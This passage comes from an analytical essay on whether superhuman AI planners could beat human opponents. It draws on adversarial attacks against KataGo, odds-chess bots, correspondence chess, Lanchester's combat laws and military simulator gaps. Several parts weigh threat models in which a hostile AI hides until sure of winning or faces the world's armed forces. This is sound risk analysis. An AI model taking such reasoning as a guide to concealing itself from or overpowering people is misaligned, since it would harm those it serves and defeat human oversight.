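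Repeating the training against the patched version of KataGo exposed a more serious flaw. A Go player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo could have saved the ring, but its network evaluates groups of this shape incorrectly. Its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

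This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best people. By the bound, KataGo's exploitability was at least about 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5. More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but in 50 games at each setting the attacker still won 82% against a million visits per move and 72% against ten million. Searching ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker used about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

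The attacker beats KataGo but is otherwise a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle, because each of the three would need a higher rating than the one it beats.

People could also carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the ring attack against several other strong programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. Keeping a planner secret is therefore only a partial defence if it shares a flaw with programs that anyone can study. The attacking program itself transferred less well to other publicly available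 programs, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

### Attempts to repair the flaw

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. This worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move with a slightly different ring.

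*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences, each against newly trained attackers. The first was KataGo's continuing practice on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to stop the latest attack and the attacker then looked for another. The third was a new program with a different type of neural network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this makes it misjudge large groups. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players, but only with a great deal of search.

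| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more such positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
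| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then needed to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions blocked the recapture. The other attacks were variations on the ring that a person would find no harder to handle than the original. Since changing the network did not remove the flaw, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only copies of itself may never meet a position that reveals a blind spot they all share.

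The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and more training did not help it. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, searching for new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. The owner of a planner can therefore repair a known flaw quickly, but an opponent needs to find only one flaw that the owner has missed. The separately trained attacker found one with less than 5% of the computing used for the program it beat.

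The problem appears to be unsolved. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) still cites the original 97% result to show that game-playing programs are vulnerable to such attacks. No later defence seems to have held against newly trained attackers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on the KataGo networks of 2025 and 2026, so their exploitability is unknown. Tseng and colleagues suggest several untried remedies, such as training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks, or letting the program learn during the contest while the attacker is still looking for a flaw.

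For premise 2, the Go results mean that a planner can be far better than every person in ordinary play and still lose almost every game to a prepared opponent. To prepare, though, the attackers needed a copy of the program, many practice games and the equivalent of 2,223 days on one powerful graphics processor. An army that first meets an enemy's planner in battle cannot have prepared this way unless it has stolen a copy or studied a similar system. An AI agent built on a publicly available model is more exposed, because defenders can rehearse against the same model.

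### Why Niemeijer found no such weakness

An expert who knew about KataGo's weakness could exploit it in nearly every game. Niemeijer won only one of his 20 games against Ataraxos, so he evidently found no weakness that severe. This is good evidence that a champion cannot quickly find such a flaw through ordinary play and preparation.

Human players' failure to exploit a flaw is weak evidence that the flaw does not exist. Many Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before the attack, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited its weakness involving ring-shaped groups of stones. An attacking program trained against a frozen copy of KataGo found it. Sokota and colleagues do not report such a test on Ataraxos, but they have published its code, so others could run one.

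A smaller weakness would also have been hard for Niemeijer to notice. A trick that raised his expected score from 15% to 25% would have gained him two points in 20 games, which he could not have distinguished from luck. Ataraxos randomizes its starting arrangement each game, so he could not replay a successful game move by move, as one can against a program that always chooses the same reply.

Ataraxos may be less exploitable than KataGo. Its training penalises predictable play, and Tseng and colleagues say the related method behind DeepNash might find and remove flaws like the ring. However, nobody has measured whether it does.

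### When both sides have planners

An opponent that cannot find the planner's flaws may still get a planner of its own. Correspondence chess has been a test of this for years. Players send each other moves over months, and in world championship finals they may use any chess program. *World Championship 29 Final*, the official International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) record of an event that began in 2015, lists the usual allowance of 50 days for every ten moves.

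The following counts come from CCLA, the Correspondence Chess League of America:

| Final | Games | White won | Drawn | Black won | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 120 | 22 | 90 | 8 | 75.0% |
| 26th | 136 | 20 | 112 | 4 | 82.4% |
| 27th | 136 | 13 | 120 | 3 | 88.2% |
| 28th | 136 | 17 | 116 | 3 | 85.3% |
| 29th | 136 | 8 | 123 | 5 | 90.4% |
| 30th | 136 | 6 | 127 | 3 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 136 | 12 | 121 | 3 | 89.0% |
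| 32nd | 136 | 7 | 119 | 10 | 87.5% |

The draw rate for the 32nd final, played from 2020 to 2022, understates how rarely these players beat each other. According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, one competitor lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and without his games the draw rate was 116 out of 120, or 97%. His losses may have had little to do with chess, since a commenter in the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio* checked a couple of them with Stockfish and found the final positions even. Jon Edwards became champion on a tie-break with 2 wins and 14 draws. Results were very different before strong programs existed. Hans Berliner won the 5th championship with 12 more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*.

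The bound explains the pattern because, if both players have low exploitability, the result must be close to the game value, which in chess is probably a draw. Extra computing power does not seem to produce many wins at this level either. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), another forum thread, a commenter counted 55 draws so far, even though he believed one competitor was using a very powerful machine. Another commenter thought there might be only one decisive game, and only because someone miscopied the program's move.

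Organisers who want decisive games now change the starting position. The Spectator reports that a leading championship for chess programs begins its games from risky, unbalanced openings. ICCF has tried something similar, according to Uski's forum discussion, *ICCF tries to value draws*. Between strong planners, the starting position then has much more influence on who wins.

### What people learned from Go programs

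Opponents who can't use a planner during play can still study one beforehand. Go is the best game for measuring the effect of such study, because there are records of professional games from long before and after AlphaGo's victory in 2016.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to judge 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also left known sequences earlier, and their new moves improved more than their familiar ones.

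Go players seem to have learned something general from the programs rather than simply memorising their moves. Shin and colleagues found that about 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and that these moves improved too. So did moves made after move 20, by which point nearly every game has reached a position that no earlier game contained, and replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that people seem to improve when they can see a program's reasoning, such as the continuations it considered.

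Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, confirm the improvement in a separate analysis of 749,190 moves and find it strongest early in the game, when uncertainty is highest. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* found a similar improvement in 2.8 million decisions by elite chess players. Their play improved markedly after personal computers and the internet spread in the late 1990s, and again after neural networks reached chess in the late 2010s.

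The best Go players have studied programs and now make fewer mistakes for a planner to exploit, but they still make enough to lose. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much unsettled areas of the board depend on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Since AlphaGo, professionals have kept more of these areas open at once, as programs do, although the trend began around 2008. In balanced positions, people's error rate still rises as these areas accumulate, while the programs' error rate seems to stay low.

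Learning from the same program may also have drawbacks. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, found that Go programs advanced professionals' knowledge but reduced the diversity of their play. Shin and colleagues found more novelty, but the two findings are compatible if many players adopted the same new moves. Less diverse play could make human opponents easier to predict, and players who learn from one program may also pick up its blind spots.

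### Does planning software equalise opponents?

Lohn (2020), in *What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War*, argues that computers are likely to equalise the sides in war, as they have in chess. He points to the 2018 world championship between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana, who prepared with computers but played without them. All 12 regular games were draws. Caruana has said that computers help Black, who is at a disadvantage from moving second, by revealing playable moves that people had dismissed. Lohn expects computer planning to help weaker sides in war in the same way. He also expects the technology to spread, because companies and universities develop most of it.

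The correspondence results support the part about chess. White won 18% of games in the 25th final and only 5% in the 32nd, so moving second has become much less of a disadvantage. But better planning on both sides moves the result towards the game value, which in chess is close to even, so these results do not show that planning makes unequal sides equal. In Connect Four, the first player always wins if both sides play perfectly. Lohn himself notes that perfect play in war might lead to victory, since the two sides do not have the same pieces or moves. If the stronger army would win with perfect play on both sides, giving both sides excellent planners would remove the weaker side's best hope, which is a mistake by the stronger one.

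The advantage cancels out only if both sides also have planners of similar quality. Lohn acknowledges that some countries could have better computers, more of them, or better training data. The effect of computing power depends on how large the difference is and on how much both sides already have. When Cerioli and colleagues had KataGo play against itself, the version with 1,000 visits per move beat the version with 2 by an average of 58 points, in a game where a close result is a few points. But Obscuro gained very little from doubling its thinking time once it had several seconds per move. A rival with a tenth of the computers may therefore be far behind or nearly level, depending on how much extra search still improves the plans.

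Better methods can outweigh more training data. Ataraxos became a stronger Stratego player than DeepNash because its methods were better, even though it trained on about 160 million games and DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion. A state could lose a lead built on huge spending if a rival found a cheaper method. Records of real battles might give a more lasting advantage, since self-play cannot generate them.

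The effect of an earlier start is easier to study because chess computers reached some countries long before others. Western players could buy them from 1977, while Soviet players had practically no access until the late 1980s, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How much can AI improve human performance*. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this difference to study more than 20,000 players and found that access to the machines improved their results. INSEAD's *How AI training redefines skill enhancement and strategy for competitive advantage* reports that players without human training partners benefited most. The machines therefore reduced differences among the people who had them and gave those people an edge over everyone else. In Go, Choi and colleagues found larger gains among younger players and in countries with more exposure to AI.

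Early access to chess computers gave Western players an advantage that was far from decisive. Soviet players held the world title throughout the decade when only Western players had the machines. Those computers were much weaker than the champions, so a lead in today's planners could matter more. Gaessler and Piezunka also found that players who trained against machines did not learn to exploit typical human mistakes, because they did not encounter them in training.

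A side that cannot match its opponent's planner can try to avoid the situations the planner has prepared for. In the second game of the 2018 match, Caruana played a rare tenth move that his computers had found. Lohn thinks the move may have been weaker than the usual ones, but it unsettled Carlsen, who was now playing alone against computer analysis. Seven moves later, Carlsen passed up a promising continuation for a safer one because he suspected that Caruana was still following his preparation. Carlsen drew the game, which in chess is a good result for the less prepared player. In war, Lohn expects the out-planned side to retreat or to steer the fighting into situations with little data, and it would have many more ways to do so than a chess player has.

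## How large a handicap better planning can overcome

AlphaZero and Ataraxos won their matches from an even start. Most conflicts start uneven, and premise 3 is that better plans can make up for a large shortage of resources. Chess players can measure this directly with a handicap, also called odds, in which the stronger player removes some of their own pieces before the first move. If the two players then score 50% each, the missing pieces are worth as much as the difference in skill.

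### How a program learns to play from behind

An ordinary chess engine, or chess-playing program, chooses the move that does best against the strongest reply. This works badly when the engine plays without a rook. Every move then loses against perfect replies, so the engine has little basis for preferring a move that a person would find hard to answer over one that is easy to answer.

The Leela odds bots, by contrast, learned which positions people tend to misplay. Their developers adapted them from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's ideas, and trained them against neural networks that imitate human players. Suppose a bot that is far behind has two possible moves. A solid move gives it an expected score of 5% whatever the opponent does. A trap gives it 1% if the opponent finds the only good reply and 50% otherwise. An engine that assumes perfect replies will make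 the solid move. But if people miss the good reply 30% of the time, the trap has an expected score of 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 16%, and the odds bot will set it. The bots also seek complicated positions and avoid exchanging pieces, because people make fewer mistakes with fewer pieces on the board.

More search can weaken this kind of play. An earlier version got worse beyond about 1,000 simulations per move, because the search found the replies that refuted its own best traps. The developers now use a method, described in *Search-contempt* (2025), that limits the strength of the opponent's replies within the search. The method grew out of work on odds chess.

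Setting traps makes a bot more vulnerable to a perfect opponent, but a bot playing without a rook would almost certainly lose to that opponent anyway. Practically every point it scores comes from its opponent's mistakes.

### Results against masters and grandmasters

The strictest test of the bots took place on 29 November 2025, when 19 players met at a club in Jerusalem to play them over the internet for prize money. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. The bot moved at the speed of blitz chess, in which each side has only a few minutes, and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that in the 31 games the bot started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

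The bot's opponents in these games had an average rating of 2166, which is strong club level, and the best was an International Master rated 2463. The bot's performance rating, the rating at which a player would be expected to match its score against these opponents, was 2321. Against players with a national or international title, its performance rating was 2417.

The people who won generally simplified the position until their extra material decided the game, while the bot won by keeping the board so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, scores accuracy by using Stockfish to estimate how much each move lowers a player's chance of winning. No human won with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90 to 92%. These figures probably make the task look harder than it was, because a player who starts far ahead and stays there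 will get a high score almost automatically.

In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, the rook-odds bot won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, mostly with 3 minutes per player plus 2 seconds per move. *Man and machine* (The Spectator Australia, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost an online blitz series by 14 to 2 despite having an extra knight.

The developers tried a larger handicap in early 2026. Their bot started without its queen, and its opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the contest, which offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. The bot scored more than 86% in the first 300 games against such players, so the organisers gave everyone an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 further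 games. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize. He lost more than he won on his first day but finished ahead by 20 to 14, and he said many earlier games against the queen-odds bot had helped him. The bot used a network trained for rook odds, because nobody had trained one for this handicap.

| Missing from the bot's side | Opponent | Time per player | Points, bot to human | Bot's score |
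|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 90 min + 30 s per move | 22–9 | 71% |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s per move | 44.5–14.5 | 75% |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 | 88% |
| Queen (opponent missing a knight) | Felix Xie, International Master | 3 min + 1 s per move | 32–25 | 56% |
| Queen (opponent missing a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 min + 1 s per move | 14–20 | 41% |

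From these results, the developers estimate that in a game with 90 minutes each, a person needs a rating of about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, to break even at knight odds. They estimate about 2400 for rook odds and suggest about 2000 for two knights. So the best players should still beat the bot at knight odds if they have enough time, and most serious club players should lose to it even with an extra rook.

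Most of the evidence comes from the people who build the bots, and nobody seems to have repeated the Jerusalem test independently. The opponents were volunteers, and most played casual blitz online. With only 31 games, luck could move the performance rating by more than 100 points either way. The figure for knight odds is based on even fewer games, since only two in Jerusalem used that handicap. Other flaws make the bot look weaker than it is. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings. The bot also tends to allow an early draw by repetition when its opponent has started well, and weaker players took the draw.

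### Thinking time as a resource

The two sets of rook-odds games also give a rough estimate of how much thinking time is worth. The bot's performance rating was 2909 in blitz but only 2321 when people had 90 minutes. The Leela Chess Zero project concludes that long thinking time is worth about 600 Elo points to a person at these odds, compared with a usual estimate of 500 for ordinary chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a 600-point gap means that someone who breaks even against the bot with 90 minutes would score about 3% in blitz.

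This comparison is rough because the two groups of opponents had very different average ratings, 2714 and 2166. But the queen-for-knight contest showed the same pattern. The bot's performance rating was over 100 points higher in the faster games, although some of this difference came from players gaining experience before they switched to the slower ones. The extra second per move mattered because people needed more than 70 moves on average to beat the bot, so it added over a minute to their original three minutes.

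Going from 3 minutes to 90 is therefore worth more to the human player than the difference between an extra knight and an extra rook, which the developers put at about 200 points. A defender who can slow a contest down gains thinking time without giving up material. Obscuro's small gains from doubled thinking time suggest that a planner that already thinks quickly is unlikely to benefit as much from the same delay. An attacker with a fast planner therefore has good reason to keep the contest moving quickly, and a defender has good reason to build in pauses.

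### An amateur with an extra queen

Before the odds bots became strong, the blogger titotal tried to find out how many extra pieces an ordinary player needs to beat an engine (*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*). titotal estimated their own strength at about 1100 on the FIDE scale and played against Stockfish 14, which had an estimated rating of 3549.

With an extra queen, titotal won 9 of 10 games against Stockfish. With two extra bishops, they won about half. With an extra rook, they needed about 20 games to draw one and another 30 to win one, and with an extra knight they lost every time. The rook helped less than its nominal value suggests because it starts in a corner and usually comes into play late, and by then Stockfish had won back most of the material.

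titotal's method was to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale, where a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, the player with the extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. If the two sides exchange all their knights and bishops, it becomes 27 against 18, a lead of 50%. Exchanges also leave the engine fewer pieces with which to set traps.

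The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity facing a superhuman AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster, and argued that the amateur should expect to lose whatever the details of the game. titotal answered that, by the same reasoning, Stockfish would be certain to win without its queen, which is false. Some handicaps are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome, and people who discover a hostile AI early might have an advantage of that size.

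Some readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent because nobody had designed it to play from behind. The odds bots have since proved them right. In blitz, a person with an extra queen now needs to be close to International Master strength to break even, which is over 1,000 points above titotal's rating. Thinking time may account for part of this gap, but much of the improvement must come from training a planner for the handicap. The size of handicap that a planner can overcome therefore depends on the planner as well as the game, and a test with one program can badly underestimate what the next can do.

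Another reader objected that a hostile AI would avoid discovery until it was sure of winning, so the conflict might never start with the AI at its weakest. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* noted that chess has no equivalent of acting outside the rules. A losing player could overturn the board, but that would count as a forfeit unless the player could also coerce the opponent or the judges. Both objections are reasonable, but they shift the argument from planning to concealment and coercion, which require their own resources. titotal concedes that chess cannot be used to estimate how large an advantage humans would need in a real conflict.

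Extra material also helps less when a player doesn't know how to use it. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who now helps develop the odds bots, who says an extra knight makes up for a gap of about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is around International Master level. It makes up for about 600 points when that player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, a strong tournament player, even when he played without his queen.

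### Lanchester's laws

In war, the closest counterpart to missing pieces is having fewer soldiers, tanks or aircraft. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better each unit must be to make up for smaller numbers.

Let A and B be the numbers of units that the two sides still have in action. One unit of side A puts enemy units out of action at the rate α, and one unit of side B does so at the rate β. If every unit can see the enemy and aim at a target, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are firing:

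dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives αA dA = βB dB. Integrating both sides gives Lanchester's square law:

αA² − βB² = constant

The side with the larger term at the start wins. The two sides are even when αA² = βB², so a force outnumbered three to one needs nine times its opponent's effectiveness per unit to match it. Force size is squared because the larger side has more units firing and also takes fewer hits per unit.

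If 1,000 units fight 3,000 of equal quality, the larger side still has √(3,000² − 1,000²), or about 2,828 units, when the smaller side is wiped out, so it loses only about 172. If the smaller side's units are four times as effective, the larger side still wins and keeps about 2,236 units.

A different assumption gives a much smaller penalty for being outnumbered. If units fight one-on-one duels, the larger side cannot bring all its numbers to bear at once. The equations become dA/dt = −βAB and dB/dt = −αAB, and the same steps lead to the linear law:

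αA − βB = constant

Under the linear law, a force outnumbered three to one needs only three times the effectiveness per unit. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) associates this law with ancient combat and the square law with modern forces that can aim or concentrate their fire. But the linear law also applies to modern indirect fire, such as artillery shelling an area, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025). There, a larger force loses more units to the same number of shells because it presents more targets.

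The laws do not measure planning separately, because the rates α and β also include weapons, training, terrain and surprise. A good plan can improve only some of these, but it can also change who fights whom, which may be its most powerful effect. Suppose that the 1,000 units, with no advantage in quality, catch the 3,000 in separate groups and fight one group at a time. By the square law, each fight subtracts the square of the group's size from the square of the smaller army's size. With nine groups of about 333, the total subtracted is 9 × 333², or roughly 1,000², so the two armies are even. With ten equal groups, the smaller army wins. Good manoeuvre could therefore be worth as much as a ninefold advantage in quality, but only if the opponent lets the groups fight alone, which a competent staff would try to prevent.

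Jensen (2026) argues in *The Art of Swarming* that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly for an army to concentrate its forces. Jensen thinks drone swarms can restore the offensive if commanders have a clear concept for using them, so numbers alone may not be enough.

The equations fit some real battles better than others. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports an analysis of the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima in which the square law accounted for 99% of the variation in the data. But the linear law accounted for 90%, so even a good fit may not show clearly which law applied. Neither law described the daily casualties well in the 1943 tank battle at Kursk.

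Differences in quality between modern armies have usually been far smaller than ninefold. The military historian Trevor Dupuy estimated that 100 German soldiers in the Second World War were worth about 120 American or British ones in combat. Even this may be too high. The Dupuy Institute points out that German divisions, unlike American and British ones, did not count lightly wounded men who were treated at the division's aid station and returned to duty, which made the Germans look somewhat more effective than they were. A 20% advantage offsets an enemy with 20% more soldiers, but not one with three times as many.

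### Quantity against quality in RAND's study

In the RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) use Lanchester's square law to examine whether AI favours better weapons or more of them. They start with a comparison from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet fighter was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. Under the square law, three Mustangs for every Me 262 would cancel that advantage. Burdette and colleagues suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest quality advantage any side can achieve against a sophisticated rival.

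ScienceBlog illustrates the result with 300 advanced autonomous fighters against 950 cheaper drones. Under the square law, the fighters' term is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. Under the linear law, the terms are 9 × 300 = 2,700 and 950, so the fighters win with about 194 left. The winner therefore depends on the choice of law as well as the quality of the aircraft. The linear law might be closer to the truth if the fighters could hide, attack and withdraw before most of the drones came within range.

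The argument about AI depends on cost. An uncrewed aircraft needs no pilot training, ejection seat or life support. RAND estimates, according to ScienceBlog, that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. A state could therefore buy 4.7 robotic fighters for the price of one J-20. This would offset a quality disadvantage of about 22 to one (4.7²) under the square law, but only 4.7 to one under the linear law.

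RAND's conclusions are more cautious than this arithmetic. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* summarizes them: cheap uncrewed systems could gain a growing cost advantage for some applications, but the most advanced weapons will still have important roles. RAND also warns the United States not to assume that an early lead in AI will let it escape these trends. If RAND is right, AI may strengthen the side that can build the most machines as much as the side with the best planner. A state could have both, but an agent without factories would lack the machines and have no quick way to get them.

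### Skill and the Gulf War of 1991

Some battles have been far more one-sided than numbers or weapons alone would predict. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait and lost about 240 of its roughly 795,000 troops to enemy action. In one battle, 73 Easting, an American unit with nine tanks and about a dozen other armoured vehicles destroyed 28 Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes without losing anyone.

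The political scientist Stephen Biddle, in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), argues that neither technology nor skill alone can explain such low losses. American marines with older tanks also suffered few losses, so the newest equipment cannot have been the whole cause. Earlier armies with large advantages in skill, such as Germany's in 1940, had lost a much greater share of their soldiers. Biddle argues that the two advantages multiplied each other. Iraqi crews often piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which showed attackers where the tanks were and did little to stop a shell. They also posted too few lookouts. American gunners could exploit these mistakes from long range because their thermal sights worked through blowing sand.

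To test this, Biddle used a computer simulation of 73 Easting. When he corrected the Iraqi mistakes or took away the American technology, simulated American losses rose sharply. In *Military Power* (2004), he extends the argument to a century of war. He argues that armies can survive against modern weapons if they master cover, concealment, dispersion and cooperation between different kinds of troops, and that those without these skills become more vulnerable as weapons improve.

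Critics replied to Biddle in *International Security* in 1997. Daryl Press questioned whether the combination was necessary, since the coalition was so far ahead in both skill and technology. Thomas Keaney put more weight on air power, which had attacked Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the main ground offensive. In 2001, Press disputed that explanation too, arguing that the coalition's ground forces would have won easily without the bombing. The simulation is also weaker evidence than a real battle, because it can only reproduce the effects that its designers built in, and nobody can test how the real war would have gone with better Iraqi lookouts.

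If Biddle is right, the war resembles odds chess in that the size of the victory depended heavily on the loser's mistakes, and good weapons were of little use to people who handled them badly. But the skill he describes is mostly that of thousands of soldiers who had to dig, hide, keep watch and shoot well, which a headquarters planner can't teach them in the middle of a battle. Drones could change this, since developers can copy one trained policy to every machine. The war is also a poor test of premise 3 as a whole. Individual American units sometimes fought larger forces, but the coalition was richer than Iraq, controlled the air and had months to prepare.

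### Where the chess comparison breaks down

Handicaps that chess players consider large are small as ratios of material. On the usual scale of piece values, the bot has 34 points without a rook and 30 without a queen, against 39 for its opponent, so the opponent has at most 1.3 times as much. Chess is very sensitive to material, and a master with such a lead should win with correct play. War may be more forgiving, since generals have sometimes beaten much larger armies. titotal therefore thinks that humanity would need far more than 30% more people to gain the equivalent of an extra queen. However, a newly discovered AI agent could face all the world's armed forces while still depending on people for electricity and computers. Nobody has measured whether planning can overcome a disadvantage that large.

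The rules of chess are also fixed, so a bot that has lost its rook cannot invent a new piece, get an enemy piece to change sides or bring in a third player. In a real conflict, a better planner has more ways to recover, including new technology, defections and alliances. This is a serious reason to think that chess understates the value of planning. But the opponent has more choices too, since a chess player must move every turn, while an army with superior numbers can often wait, retreat or cut off supplies.

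Both players can also see the whole board, so the odds bots can calculate exactly which continuations are possible and need to predict only which one a person will choose. In war, a planner must also guess where the enemy is. Hidden information gives a weaker side more chances to surprise its opponent, but it makes a long and precise recovery harder to calculate. The RAND team notes that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have.

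Perhaps the most important difference is that captured chess pieces do not come back, except when a pawn reaches the far end of the board. The bot can therefore make up for its missing rook gradually as its human opponent makes small errors. Lanchester's basic equations also leave out reinforcements. If 100 drones each destroy one enemy vehicle a day without losses, an enemy that brings in 80 new vehicles a day will eventually run out, but one that brings in 120 will gain 20 vehicles a day.

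## AI planners against people in military tests

Lanchester's equations are only as accurate as their assumptions about a battle, and a military simulator contains thousands of such assumptions. A planner that trains in a simulator can learn to win by exploiting assumptions that don't hold in war. Premise 4 requires the planner's superiority to carry over to real contests, which depends on how large the simulator's errors are and how quickly engineers can correct them.

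### What creates the simulator gap

Inaccurate physics causes part of the simulator gap, the difference between the training environment and the real one. A simulator may have the wrong values for fuel use, radar range or missile reliability, and small errors compound over a long plan. Suppose all ten steps of a plan must succeed, and the simulator gives each a 95% chance when the true figure is 90%. The planner will calculate about a 60% chance of success, when the true chance is about 35%.

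A simulator can also leave out things that people can do. If its programmers never thought of an enemy sinking an old ship to block a harbour, the planner will never encounter a blocked harbour in training, and it will overrate the position of a fleet in port.

The opponent may also behave unlike anyone the planner practised against. Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a US military test in which eight Marines spent six days walking around so that engineers could train a system to detect people. The engineers then challenged the Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. That system did not plan, but a planner trained by self-play has a similar weakness, as the ring attack on KataGo showed.

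Searching through more plans can make simulator errors more harmful. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that would each succeed half the time, using a simulator whose estimates are off by about 5 percentage points in either direction. The highest estimate will typically be about 63%, because the planner favors plans whose errors make them look better. With 10,000 such plans, the highest estimate will typically be about 69%, but the chosen plan will still succeed only half the time. Ataraxos's designers ran into a related problem when they let its search stray too far from its trained policy.

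Engineers can narrow the part of the gap between simulation and reality that comes from physics. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program called Swift to fly a racing drone in a simulator. They then flew the real drone, recorded where its motion and its camera-based position estimates differed from the simulator's predictions, added those differences to the simulator and trained Swift again. About 50 seconds of real flight provided enough data, and Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Another common method is to vary the simulator's physics at random during training so the program learns to handle a range of conditions. Neither method adds options to the simulator that nobody thought of, and an army cannot record how an enemy fights in a war before it starts.

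Methods like those behind Ataraxos need a simulator that is both fast and accurate, as Sokota and colleagues acknowledge, but for war these requirements conflict. If a simulated battle takes one minute on one computer, 10,000 computers would need 11 days to simulate 160 million battles, about as many as the games Ataraxos played in training. If a more detailed simulation takes an hour per battle, the same computers would need almost two years.

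Detailed simulation is already hard to fit into human wargames. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes Global 21, a game for the US Pacific Fleet played by more than 700 people over nine 20-hour days. The organisers used detailed models only to work out how the two sides found and tracked some of the ships. They still needed considerably more computers, specialists and space, and the models did not fit well with turn-based play.

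### AI pilots from the simulator to the air

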